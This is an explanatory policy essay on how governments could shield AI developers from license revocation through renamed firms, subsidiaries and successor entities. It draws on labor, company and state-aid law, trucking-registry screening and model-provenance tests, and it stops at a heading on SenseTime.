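# Successor Entities and Renaming as a Way Around AI License Revocation

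## AI licenses and what revocation takes away

An international AI license would be permission, under rules shared by many states, to train or run frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Revocation would withdraw that permission as a penalty for breaking the rules. Governments already license banks, airlines, power stations and drug makers, and can revoke the license of any holder who breaks its terms. AI adds a difficulty when the developer is state-backed, meaning that a government owns, funds or directs it, or would act to protect it. Such a government can give the same researchers, chips and models to a successor entity, which is any organization that takes over the revoked developer's work, whatever its legal form. The government can then insist that the new organization has broken no rule.

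No international AI license exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) surveys the international instruments on AI and finds only one that is binding, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. That treaty imposes no duties on states that are specific to general-purpose models, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). The other instruments are recommendations, declarations and voluntary commitments, such as the New Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which more than eighty states and organizations endorsed, including the United States and China. Any account of how revocation would work therefore has to rely on draft agreements and on national measures that partly resemble revocation.

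### What the license would cover

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described two stages at which a government could require a license. A developer would need a deployment license to release a new frontier model widely, and would keep the license only while meeting a set of safety standards. A development license would come before training, and its conditions might include security good enough to stop thieves from copying the model, a register of safety incidents, and a risk assessment before each new training run. They thought a deployment license might be inadequate by itself, because a thief can steal a model before its release and because developers use models internally before selling them.

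The campaign group ControlAI divides the permission differently. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal for Britain, has three licenses:

- A training license, for any developer whose run exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps that a training run consumes). Applicants would have to submit plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
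- A compute license, for cloud companies and data centers that can perform more than 10¹⁷ operations per second, which is roughly the output of a hundred Nvidia H100 chips.
- An application license, for anyone who builds on a licensed model. Approval would be automatic unless the work made the model significantly more capable.

A developer that lost all three could not start large training runs, operate large data centers or build new products on licensed models. If its license also covered running models, it would have to switch off the models it already serves to customers. With revocation alone, the developer would keep its employees, chips and files.

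Some drafts add harsher powers. *A Narrow Path* (2025), a treaty plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues that ControlAI promotes, would let regulators revoke licenses permanently, fire teams, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. Those powers would prevent much of the evasion, but they would belong to national regulators, so a state that protects its developer would have to use them against that same developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also relies on national governments. It envisages national regimes that approve training runs in advance and an international agency that monitors and harmonizes them. The agency could presumably object if a government failed to revoke a license, but revoking it would still be up to that government.

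### Draft agreements that license developers, and drafts that do not

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for an international agreement on AI. Only two, *A Narrow Path* and Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025), include licenses for developers or users. Hardware measures are more common. Seven proposals call for on-site inspectors, seven for a registry of chip locations, and three for a license built into the chip's firmware. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) develops the firmware license into a time-limited permission that an authority revokes by declining to renew it.

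Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits on training. The comparison shows how differently they treat the band just below the outright ban.

| Proposal | Training banned above | Lower threshold | What applies between the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensing |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Licensing |
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | Monitoring and approval of each run |
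| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | No intermediate band |

The third row is the clearest example of an agreement without developer licenses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft treaty that binds states. Each state promises to conduct no training run above the limit and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to conduct one. Runs in the monitored band need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors present at the facility. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s must be at a declared site. A lab would gain nothing by changing its name under these terms, because the inspectors approve the run, whoever proposes it. However, the article on training provides no standing ban on a developer that has cheated, so the same team could submit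 a new application the next month.

Anderljung and colleagues noted in a 2023 footnote that, at either stage, "one could license either the activity or the entity." Licensing an activity means approving a particular training run or release, while licensing an entity gives an organization a status that it keeps from one project to the next and can lose through misconduct. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment published a case for regulating entities, with rules that would often address a developer's conduct and would apply to organizations above some threshold, such as a certain annual spend on AI research.

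A spending threshold is a sensible way to decide who needs a license, but it is less help in deciding who should be refused one. A successor entity that spends as much as the old firm would also have to apply, but it would do so with a clean record unless someone had the authority to attribute the old firm's record to it.

Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison does not cover this problem because it ends at detecting a violation. It leaves open what response should follow and sets aside questions of law and sovereignty. Scher and colleagues do name covert state-backed projects inside member countries as one of the two main threats to their agreement, alongside countries that never join.

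### The nearest things in practice

The closest a frontier developer has come to losing a license was in the United States in June 2026. On June 9, Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released two versions of a new model: Fable 5, with strong safeguards, for general use, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyberdefense. Three days later the government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. The order covered the company's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

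Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic trained a new filter against the technique. On June 26 the government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, and general access to that model returned on July 1. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

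Legally, this was an export control, and an executive order of June 2 had stated that its provisions on frontier models created no mandatory licensing requirement. Critics still called it licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites OpenAI, which then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a few trusted partners on June 26 at the government's request and got approval for a broad launch in July. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objected that the government had acted after release and without any agreed threshold of danger. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody knew what a developer had to do to qualify.

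These are fair criticisms of the process, and an international regime would need published standards before it could revoke anything with authority. The episode is more useful for showing what such an order affects. The government restricted two models and a class of users. Anthropic kept its staff, its chips, its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the right to sell all its other models. A new company name would presumably have gained it nothing. Anthropic complied the same day because it was subject to the government that gave the order. A state-backed developer would have its home government on its side, and nobody else could enforce an order so quickly.

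The Entity List comes closer to that situation, because it covers foreign firms that the United States cannot command. The US Commerce Department uses it to name foreign parties to whom exports require a license, which is usually refused. "License" has a narrower meaning here, because the exporter applies for it, either for one shipment or for a set of transactions, and the listed firm holds no permission that anyone could revoke. In January 2025 the department added Zhipu, a Beijing developer of large language models, saying that its research advanced China's military modernization.

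Once the Commerce Department listed Zhipu, American suppliers needed a license to ship it controlled goods and could expect a refusal. Zhipu could still train models in China with the people and machines it had. The department lists parties by name, so it is unclear how far a listing reaches when a firm opens a new subsidiary, as Zhipu did. The department wrote its Affiliates Rule of September 2025 to extend listings to firms at least half owned by listed parties.

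Each of the American measures does part of what revocation would require. The June directive shut down an American developer's models that were already in use. The Entity List restricts foreign developers, but only by cutting their supplies. Revoking an international license would have to do both, and against a government's wishes.

### The parts of a developer

The owners of a company that builds frontier models can separate its parts. One part is the legal person, the company in the commercial register, which signs contracts, owes debts and would hold the license. The owners appoint its managers and can found other companies whenever they like. The remaining parts build the models.

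Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people worldwide can contribute to frontier research, so an experienced team is very valuable to its next employer. Its members can also change employers and keep working in the same office.

Chips and the data centers that house them are expensive and conspicuous. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can still find most undisguised sites with 10,000 H100-class chips, and that hiding 100,000 would be difficult, though they do not rule it out. A successor entity doesn't need to hide the chips, because it can take over the lease and leave the machines in place. Inspectors would still know exactly what the site contains, but they would have the wrong company on their list.

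Weights and code are the easiest part to move, because anyone with access can copy them like any other file. A regulator who ordered a firm to delete its weights could not easily confirm that no copy survived. Funding pays for electricity and salaries, and if it comes from a state budget or fund, the government can send it to a different account.

Revocation applies to a named legal person, but the ability to build models lies in the organization's other parts. A government can replace the legal person by filing papers.

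### Lab A and its four moves

Lab A is a hypothetical AI developer with 600 researchers and two data centers that hold a total of 100,000 AI chips. A state fund owns 60 percent of it. Inspectors establish that Lab A has broken the common rules, and the international regime revokes its license.

By a rough estimate, whoever controls the two data centers after revocation could complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the point at which both Miotti and Aguirre would require a license, in less than a week. If each chip matches an H100, which performs about 989 trillion operations per second, and training uses 40 percent of that capacity, the two sites together deliver about 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second and would finish the run in about three days. This generously assumes that both sites can work on one run, but a single site with half the chips would need only six days.

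Lab A's government wants the work to continue, and it has four moves.

| Move | Who does the work afterwards | Legal tie to Lab A |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rename Lab A | The same company under an alias, that is, another name for the same legal person | It is Lab A |
| 2. Open a subsidiary under Lab A | A new company that Lab A owns | Affiliate, a separate legal person tied to Lab A by ownership |
| 3. Have the state fund create a sister company | A new company that the fund owns | Same owner, but Lab A holds no shares in it |
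| 4. Transfer everything to a military institute | A part of the state | No shareholding at all |

The 600 researchers, the chips and the weights can be identical in all four cases, but each row of the table leaves fewer records linking the new entity to Lab A. A regulator could detect the renaming from the company register, since the registration number would normally stay the same, and should be able to find the subsidiary in Lab A's own accounts. To connect the sister company with Lab A, the regulator has to trace ownership up to the state fund and back down, and needs a rule that makes the fund's other holdings relevant. The military institute has no shares to trace, so the regulator would have to base its case on the people, the machines and the models.

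## When a new developer counts as the old one

If a regulator revokes Lab A's license and later finds another organization training models in the same two data centers, the regulator has to establish how that organization is connected to Lab A. Four terms describe the possible connections, and an organization can fit more than one.

A developer that adopts an alias is still the same legal person. If Lab A files a form and becomes Polar Computing, it keeps its contracts and debts. An affiliate can be tied to the revoked developer by ownership or control, and it can be in any line of business. If Lab A owns 80 percent of a medical software firm, that firm is an affiliate even if it has never trained a large model. Taking over the revoked developer's staff or assets is enough to make an organization a successor entity, even if the developer owns no part of it. A university institute that hired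 Lab A's researchers and rented its data centers would therefore be a successor entity. A front company hides whom it acts for. A trading firm that orders chips for a supposed games studio and delivers them to Lab A is a front company, even if it employs no AI researchers.

Governments usually decide whether a rule covers an affiliate by looking at who owns or controls it. Neither test works on a successor entity with no corporate tie to the old firm, so someone has to decide how closely the new firm must resemble the old one to count as the same developer. Courts and regulators in other fields have made similar decisions many times.

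### Business and workforce in American labor law

Under the general rule of company law, as the U.S. Supreme Court summarized it in *Golden State Bottling Co. v. NLRB* (1973), a corporation that buys all of another's assets does not take on the seller's liabilities unless it agrees to, is merely a continuation of the seller, or made the deal to escape liability. Lab A's sister company might well fall under one of these exceptions, but a regulator would have to prove that the two companies are nearly identical or that they made the deal to escape liability.

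Labor law is stricter. In 1963 the Golden State Bottling Company fired a driver-salesman, Kenneth Baker, for union activities. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the right to organize, ordered the company to reinstate him with back pay. In 1968 Golden State sold the business to All American Beverages, a genuine buyer with no earlier connection to it. The Supreme Court unanimously held All American to the order because it had kept the business running with much the same staff and managers and had known about the case when it bought. All American denied knowing, but the manager who had fired Baker stayed on to run the business, and the hearing examiner did not believe the denials.

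The Court thought this was fair to the buyer, who could pay less for the business or demand an indemnity from the seller, and who was entitled to a hearing first. Nobody had to prove that the sale was a trick. Not having to prove this would help an AI regulator considerably, because a government's motives for a reorganization are hard to prove, and any organization that took over Lab A's work would know about the revocation.

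*Fall River Dyeing & Finishing Corp. v. NLRB* (1987) shows how the comparison works. Sterlingwale, a Massachusetts textile dyer, laid off its production workers in February 1982 and closed that summer. One of its former vice-presidents and the president of a major customer then founded Fall River Dyeing, acquired Sterlingwale's plant and machines, and began hiring in September. The NLRB compared the two firms' business, jobs, working conditions, supervisors, production process, products and customers, and found enough continuity to make Fall River a successor.

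The U.S. Supreme Court agreed, even though Fall River started seven months after the layoffs and recruited through newspaper advertisements. Fall River had also dropped the kind of dyeing that brought in 60 to 70 percent of Sterlingwale's business, but this did not matter either, because the remaining work used the same process on the same machines.

Fall River had to bargain with the union from the old firm, Sterlingwale, only if most of Fall River's workers had come from there, and that depended on the date the workers were counted.

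| Date | Workers from Sterlingwale | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1982 | 18 | 21 | 86% |
| Mid-January 1983 | 36 | 55 | 65% |
| Mid-April 1983 | 52 or 53 | 107 | 49–50% |

The NLRB counted in January, when Fall River had filled most types of job and begun normal production. If it had counted in April, the firm would have escaped the duty by one or two workers. Employers can also avoid the duty by hiring other people, since a buyer doesn't have to take on the seller's staff.

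An AI regulator could borrow the NLRB's list of factors but would have to weigh them differently. The NLRB takes the employees' point of view because the law it enforces is meant to keep industrial peace. Revocation is meant to stop an organization from repeating a dangerous violation, so training code, model weights and chips matter more than supervisors and job titles.

### Owners behind companies, and reused names

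Courts sometimes disregard the legal boundary between a company and its owner, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. American courts generally require evidence that the owner and company operated as one, for example by mixing their money, and that respecting the boundary would lead to fraud or injustice. English courts pierce the veil more rarely. In *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), Lord Sumption limited the power to cases where someone already under a legal obligation or restriction deliberately evades it through a company they control.

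*Gilford Motor Co v Horne* (1933) fits that description. Horne, a former managing director, had promised not to solicit Gilford's customers. He then solicited them through a new company whose shares he did not hold himself, and the court issued an injunction against both him and the company. Lab A's sister company looks similar, except that the state fund founds it, while the restriction applies to Lab A. The restriction must also exist before the evasion. If the fund had created the sister company a year before inspectors arrived, evasion would be harder to argue.

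Courts sometimes treat a state and a company it owns as the same party. In *First National City Bank v. Banco Para el Comercio Exterior de Cuba* (1983), the Supreme Court presumed that a state's companies are separate from the state, but set that presumption aside because Cuba had dissolved the bank that brought the claim and moved its assets elsewhere in the state. Citibank could therefore deduct the value of its seized Cuban branches from what it owed the Cuban bank. However, Citibank already held the disputed money, while a regulator would rarely hold Lab A's chips.

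Britain has a narrower and more mechanical rule for "phoenix companies", which fail and reappear under nearly the same name. Section 216 of the Insolvency Act 1986 applies to anyone who was a director of a company in the twelve months before it went into insolvent liquidation. For five years, that person may not help to form or manage a business that uses the failed company's name, or one similar enough to suggest a connection. A court can give permission, and there are exceptions, including one for buyers of the business who notify its creditors. Breaking the rule is a crime and makes the person liable for the new company's debts.

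This rule is quick to apply but easy to avoid, because a regulator checks only two names and a list of directors. The directors can run the same business from the same building under an unrelated name, and a state that wanted to protect Lab A would lose little by choosing such a name.

### Alitalia and its replacement

The closest precedent for a state-backed successor involves Alitalia, Italy's flag carrier, which had private owners but had been insolvent and in state-supervised administration since May 2017. Italy lent it 600 million euros that month, another 300 million in October, and 400 million in 2019, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2023/2160* (2023). European Union law forbids most such subsidies because they disadvantage unsubsidized competitors, and a government that has paid an illegal one must recover it from the recipient.

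In 2020 Italy created a new state-owned airline, Italia Trasporto Aereo (ITA), to take over parts of Alitalia's business. If ITA was Alitalia's economic successor, it would have to repay the illegal state aid Alitalia had received. It would not be liable if the two were sufficiently different, a condition that EU law calls economic discontinuity. EU courts assess this using several criteria, including which assets are transferred, the price, who owns the two businesses, the timing of the transfer and its economic logic.

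On September 10, 2021, before ITA had flown, the Commission decided both questions. The 900 million euros lent in 2017 was illegal aid that Italy had to recover from Alitalia, but ITA was not the successor and owed nothing. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for competition, gave the reasons in her *Statement by Executive Vice-President Vestager on the Commission decisions*:

- ITA would operate fewer than half of Alitalia's aircraft, serve fewer destinations, and use only as many airport slots as those aircraft needed.
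- Alitalia would sell its ground handling and maintenance businesses by open tender. ITA could bid only for the handling business at Rome's main airport and a minority stake in maintenance.
- The Alitalia brand would go to the highest bidder.
- ITA would hire far fewer people, from the market as well as from Alitalia, under new contracts.
- ITA would not bid for Alitalia's loyalty program, so customers would not pass directly from one airline to the other.

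The Commission also approved 1.35 billion euros of state capital for ITA, because a private shareholder might have made the same investment. In March 2023 it found the 2019 loan illegal too, and ANSA (2023) reported that ITA would again not have to repay it, which left the debt with an insolvent company that no longer flew.

Alitalia made its last flight on October 14, 2021, and ITA began flying the next day. ITA also bought the Alitalia brand for 90 million euros. Former employees sued, arguing that their jobs should have moved with the business, as European labor law normally requires. In June 2023 a court considering the reinstatement of 77 of them found that the activity had continued without interruption, according to Avionews.

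The Tribunale di Roma's *Rinvio pregiudiziale* (2025) reached the same view of the facts in another case. ITA had used Alitalia's aircraft, slots, routes and staff. It had received 29,451 applications and hired about 1,200 people by its first day, 99 percent of them from Alitalia. The judge did not treat the Commission's decision as binding, because it concerned subsidies rather than employment and rested on a plan not yet carried out.

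The Commission and the Rome judge disagreed partly because they compared the two airlines differently. The Commission emphasized how much ITA was leaving behind, while the judge emphasized where ITA's staff and equipment had come from. Almost all of ITA came from Alitalia, but its first 1,200 hires equaled roughly 18 percent of the approximately 6,650 people Alitalia's flying business had employed, so most of that workforce had not moved.

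In September 2023, while the lawsuits were under way, Italy's government decreed that sales of this kind were liquidations, in which jobs do not follow the business, whenever the Commission had ruled out economic continuity. Italy's Constitutional Court rejected a challenge to the decree as inadmissible in July 2025, explaining in *Inammissibili le questioni di costituzionalità sul passaggio degli addetti del lotto Aviation* (2025) that the sale was a liquidation under older law anyway. The Tribunale di Roma instead viewed the sale as keeping a going concern alive, and in September 2025 it referred the question to the EU's Court of Justice. The Italian government's Dipartimento per gli Affari Europei (2026) listed the case as being before that court in early 2026, more than four years after the changeover.

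For AI, the Commission's reliance on size is the most worrying part. Size makes sense as a criterion for airlines, because a smaller airline probably gains less of an unfair advantage from old subsidies. But a successor that took only 45,000 of Lab A's 100,000 chips could still, on the same assumptions as before, complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six and a half days. Lab A's government could satisfy a test like the Commission's by leaving most of the organization behind, and still keep the chips it needed.

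A related question has since reached the Court of Justice, in a case listed by the Dipartimento per le Politiche Europee (2026). The recipient of illegal aid would put its business into a new company, which would then pass to the recipient's own parent. The referring court asks whether this is economic continuity and therefore evasion. Lab A could do almost the same by opening a subsidiary and selling it to the state fund.

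Whoever decides first may have the most influence. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *State aid in the context of the Covid-19 pandemic* (2026) describes a dispute over 3.4 billion euros of Dutch aid to the airline KLM. The Commission had treated KLM and its subsidiaries as the only recipients. On largely the same facts, a lower court also counted Air France and the group's holding company. In November 2026 the Court of Justice agreed that the right test was whether companies formed one "economic unit". But it overturned the lower court's ruling because that court had substituted its own weighing of the evidence without showing that the Commission's conclusion was implausible.

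Litigation can also far outlast the advantage a developer would gain from evasion. When the Portuguese airline Air Atlantis dissolved in 1993, its dismissed staff argued that another carrier, TAP, had taken over part of its activities. *Liability for infringement of EU law* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) shows that they were still in court 33 years later, by then seeking damages from the Portuguese state. An AI regulator would need the power to suspend a suspected successor's training runs while it decided the case.

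### When a hired team is a business

An AI company has more of its value in its team than an airline, which also has aircraft and slots. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has considered whether hiring a team amounts to taking over a business. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff, including two founders, of Inflection, the developer of a chatbot called Pi. Inflection had a team of 70, according to NBC Los Angeles. Microsoft also bought a non-exclusive license to Inflection's technology and paid for a waiver of any legal claims over the hiring, but it did not buy the company or Pi.

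The CMA could review the deal only if Microsoft had acquired an "enterprise", which British law defines as the activities, or part of the activities, of a business. Equipment and staff that anyone could have assembled on the open market do not qualify. Microsoft argued that this was all it had acquired:

- Each employee had resigned and accepted a separate offer, and no offer depended on how many others accepted.
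- The technology license served only to protect the new hires from lawsuits when they used what they knew.
- Inflection still owned its products and could develop or license them as it wished.
- The team now worked on Microsoft's own assistant, Copilot.

The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) rejected these arguments. The waiver had been a condition of the job offers, so the hiring was part of an arrangement between the companies. Microsoft had obtained a team that already had projects, shared know-how and ways of working, which it could not have got by hiring the same number of strangers. The team also continued Inflection's work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. In the CMA's view, acquiring the core team and its know-how would have been enough even without the technology license, because AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people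 with the right expertise keep developing it. Microsoft also gained access to computing clusters, but the CMA did not need this to reach its conclusion. It then cleared the deal because it found no serious threat to competition.

This reasoning would cover Lab A's sister company even if all 600 researchers resigned one day and signed individual contracts the next. It would probably cover the military institute too, since the CMA looked at activities and paid little attention to legal form. An international body would find the case harder to prove than the CMA did. The CMA had legal powers to demand documents, and it relied on board papers, internal plans and a transcript of the event at which Inflection's staff heard the news. An international body would have to request Lab A's papers from the government protecting the lab. It would also need stronger proof, because its decision would close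 a laboratory, while the CMA's finding only gave the CMA jurisdiction to investigate.

### Matching new applicants with banned ones

A regulator with good records may be able to identify a successor company without waiting for a lawsuit. Trucking companies in the United States must register with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which can order dangerous ones off the road. Some of them register again as new companies, known in the industry as chameleon carriers. In 2008, 17 people died in Sherman, Texas, when a bus crashed that was operated by a new company connected with a carrier the agency had recently shut down. The FMCSA then began vetting new bus companies and household movers before granting them authority, comparing their applications with its records of existing and former carriers.

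Those two groups made up only 2 percent of new applicants in 2010. In a 2012 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested a way to screen all new applicants. It looked for those whose registration details, such as addresses, telephone numbers and officers' names, matched an older carrier's. It kept only the matches where the older carrier had a motive to disappear, such as a record of safety violations. The number of new carriers that met both conditions rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010. Of these, 18 percent later had a crash that killed or injured someone, compared with 6 percent of other new applicants.

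That threefold difference suggests that the method finds real risk, but it doesn't prove evasion in any particular case. Families share addresses, and an honest buyer may keep a failed company's telephone number. The FMCSA makes the actual finding under a separate rule, also from 2012, which lets it combine two carriers' records or shut down the new one. The factors it considers include common ownership and management, shared vehicles, drivers and customers, whether insurance continued, and what the new carrier paid for the assets. This is close to the NLRB's approach, with the advantage that a computer can produce the list of suspects.

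The FMCSA was still strengthening its checks in 2025 and 2026. In April 2025 it began verifying the identity of people who file new applications, and in December it began phasing in a replacement registration system, Motus. Identity checks should stop people from inventing applicants, but they do less against a real person who applies for someone else. A state could easily provide an employee who has genuine papers and no connection to Lab A.

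AI regulators mostly lack the records needed to match a new developer to an old one. Hadfield (2026) points out in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* that developers in the United States undergo only ordinary business registration. She proposes a confidential government registry of frontier models that would record each model's size, training computation and data, as well as the tests its developer had run. Commercial buyers would have to check that a model was registered, so a regulator could quickly take it off the market by suspending its registration. If many countries used such a registry, regulators could also check a supposedly new developer's application against the registry's records. Chip serial numbers and staff lists would be obvious additions.

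### Tracing one model to another

A successor can quickly change its officers and telephone numbers, but it may not want to discard a model that was expensive to train. Researchers have developed tests for whether one model's weights were derived from another's.

The most reliable methods compare the models' weights directly. Training starts from random numbers and adjusts them gradually. Two models that started from separate random numbers should have no detailed correspondence between their internal units, even if they learned from the same data. A copy that has been trained further keeps traces of its origin. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turned this into a statistical test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They measure the similarity between two models, then shuffle one model's internal units many times and measure again after each shuffle. If the models are unrelated, the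 true order should match no better than a shuffled one, and it has a one in a thousand chance of beating all of 999 shuffles.

The test correctly identified every related pair among the 210 pairs formed by 21 openly available models. An evader could defeat this version by shuffling the model's units, which doesn't change its behavior. The researchers therefore built a second test that first matches the corresponding units in the two models. It withstood shuffling and even the retraining of individual layers, but it lacks the first test's exact guarantee about false alarms. Both tests require access to the weights, so inspectors would need Lab A's old model and the suspected successor's new one.

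Other tests need only the models' answers. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena gave two models the same prompts and checked whether they chose the same next word or word fragment more often than unrelated models do. On two collections totaling more than 600 models, 90 to 95 percent of the flagged models were true descendants, and the test found 80 to 90 percent of all descendants. These rates are good enough to justify an inspection, but up to one accusation in ten would be false. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, so the rates may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger.

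Distillation, training a new model on an older model's outputs, weakens both kinds of test. The new model's weights start as fresh random numbers, so a comparison of weights would correctly show that it does not descend from the old one. Its answers may still resemble the old model's, but they may also resemble those of other developers' models trained on similar material. Lab A's successor could run the old model for a few weeks, collect its answers, train a new model on them and delete the original. A regulator would then do better to look for evidence of the process, such as data center logs and the training data.

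### Three hard cases

Suppose 300 of Lab A's 600 researchers resign in protest at its violation and found a safer laboratory. They raise private money, hire 200 other people, and take no weights or chips. Sixty percent of the new laboratory's staff come from Lab A and they do similar work, so it could pass the *Fall River* test. The CMA might well call the departing group an enterprise. But extending the revocation to the new laboratory would punish the people most likely to have objected to the violation, and give future dissenters a reason to stay. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and a rule that treated every such departure as evasion would do a lot of damage.

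*Golden State* suggests a compromise, because the buyer there had to remedy a violation it had not committed. The regulator could require the new laboratory to disclose where its staff came from and accept early inspections, while leaving it free to apply for its own license. The regulator would have to check that the departure was real, since a state could stage one. It should refuse the license if the state fund was financing the laboratory, or if the founders included the managers responsible for the violation.

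Suppose Lab A gives the weights of its best model, but no staff, to a military institute that has its own researchers and chips. The labor cases do not help, because the institute has hired no one from Lab A. The CMA would probably treat the weights as a bare asset, and section 216 would not apply because no name is reused. Only a test of model descent would show the connection. The institute is a successor under a definition that includes assets, and the model may be as risky as before, so the regulator should be able to forbid its use. But descent alone is not enough, because if Lab A had published the weights before revocation, thousands of unrelated companies might hold descendants of the same model. The regulator would also need to know who handed over the weights, and when.

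A slow transfer is harder to catch. Lab A's sister company starts with 200 employees of its own. Every month for two years, it hires 25 researchers from Lab A and 25 people from elsewhere. After one year it employs half of Lab A's original researchers, but they make up only 37.5 percent of its staff. After two years it employs all 600 of them, and they still make up about 43 percent. A majority test like the NLRB's would miss this transfer no matter how often the regulator counted.

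The regulator could catch it by adding up how much of Lab A had moved since a fixed date. The sister company would then reach 50 percent after a year. Used alone, this measure would miss cases like ITA, which took on only a small share of Alitalia's workforce, so a license should probably let the regulator open an investigation on either measure.

Lab A could also change gradually over the same two years, keeping its name and registration number while replacing its managers, researchers, chips and models until nothing remained of the organization that broke the rules. It would still be the same legal person, so the revocation would still apply. The regulator could decide separately, on a new application, whether to give it a license again. To judge either kind of gradual change, the regulator would need a record of what Lab A consisted of on the day of revocation, including a staff list,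 an inventory of chips and a sealed copy of the weights. Lab A's government would have strong reasons to withhold all three, so inspectors would be wise to collect them before announcing the penalty.

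## Renamed firms, new subsidiaries and front companies

Many organizations have kept operating under a new name or through a different company after a government blacklisted them. Blacklisting is milder than revoking an AI license would be, since the organization can usually keep working in its own country, but it creates a similar reason to act through another company.

A company register rarely shows why someone founded a company. A subsidiary that opens a few weeks after a blacklisting may exist to buy forbidden goods, or its parent may have started planning it long before the blacklisting. Authorities have found that some shipping lines and a cryptocurrency exchange used new companies to evade sanctions. The public evidence about the AI firms shows only that a new or unlisted company could have helped them evade sanctions.

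### New subsidiaries at Zhipu and Biren

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List on January 16, 2025. Zhipu founded another subsidiary, Zhejiang Zhipu Xinpian Technology, on February 24. Kharon, a company that sells sanctions-screening services, found it in Chinese corporate filings. Zhipu owns all of it and shares some managers with it, and its registered business includes developing AI software. It has paid-in capital of 450 million yuan (about $63 million), so it is more than a shell company.

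The new subsidiary was not on the list, so it could seek American goods on easier terms than Zhipu. It could not lawfully buy them for Zhipu, since the license requirement also applies when a listed firm is the final user. It also could not freely buy the most advanced American AI chips, which in 2025 required an export license for any buyer in China. Kharon describes a risk of diversion but reports no actual purchase. It has a commercial interest in such risks because customers pay it to find them.

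Zhipu's own disclosures suggest a more ordinary explanation. Before selling shares in Hong Kong, it gave investors the founding dates of most of its subsidiaries. It founded at least nine in 2024, before the listing, or one every 41 days on average, and at least four more in 2025, after the listing. A new subsidiary within 39 days therefore roughly matches its earlier pace. A week after founding this one, Zhipu announced more than a billion yuan of funding from investors that included state-owned firms in Hangzhou, the capital of Zhejiang province. The subsidiary may have been part of that deal.

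Zhipu also told investors that the listing had done it no material harm, because it had not relied on goods covered by US export rules between 2022 and mid-2025. A company selling shares has a reason to play down bad news, but Zhipu's accounts are consistent with the claim. Research spending rose from 859 million yuan in the first half of 2024 to 1.59 billion in the first half of 2025. Zhipu rented computing power from other companies and warned investors that the United States might restrict such rentals too.

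The listing did bar American investors from buying into Zhipu's share offering. Caixin's *China’s Zhipu AI Jumps in Hong Kong Debut* (2026) nevertheless put the company's value at about $7.1 billion on its first day of trading, almost a year after the listing. If Zhipu's account is right, the company had little need for a successor entity, whereas a developer that lost an AI license would need one to keep training.

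In March 2025, Zhipu's parent company converted from a limited liability company into a joint-stock company, an ordinary step before selling shares in China. Its official English name is now Knowledge Atlas Technology. It is still the same legal person, so the new name is an alias and the listing still applies, but an exporter who searched only for "Zhipu" might not recognize the company.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Entity List Additions* (2023) added 13 Chinese entities to the US Commerce Department's Entity List on October 17, 2023, including Biren, a Shanghai company that designs AI chips, and several of its subsidiaries. Kharon found that Biren founded two more subsidiaries after the rule came out, Shanghai Biren Semiconductor Technology and Shanghai Aoyan Technology, both in the chip design business. About a year and a half later, neither faced any US restriction.

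The first of those names includes "Biren", which would be a strange choice for a company meant to hide its owner. The listing also hurt Biren more than Zhipu's listing hurt Zhipu. According to Tom's Hardware, it limited Biren's access to foreign technology and suppliers and contributed to a loss that year, and the company has since relied more on Chinese suppliers. Even if Biren could get American goods freely through its new subsidiaries, this evidently did not make up for the access it had lost.

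The Commerce Department could have listed any of these subsidiaries by name. The committee that decides adds an entry by majority vote, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the Biren rule, and removes one by unanimous vote. The Affiliates Rule would cover wholly owned subsidiaries automatically, but the bureau's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended through January 10, 2027.

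### SenseTime and the companies the listing left out

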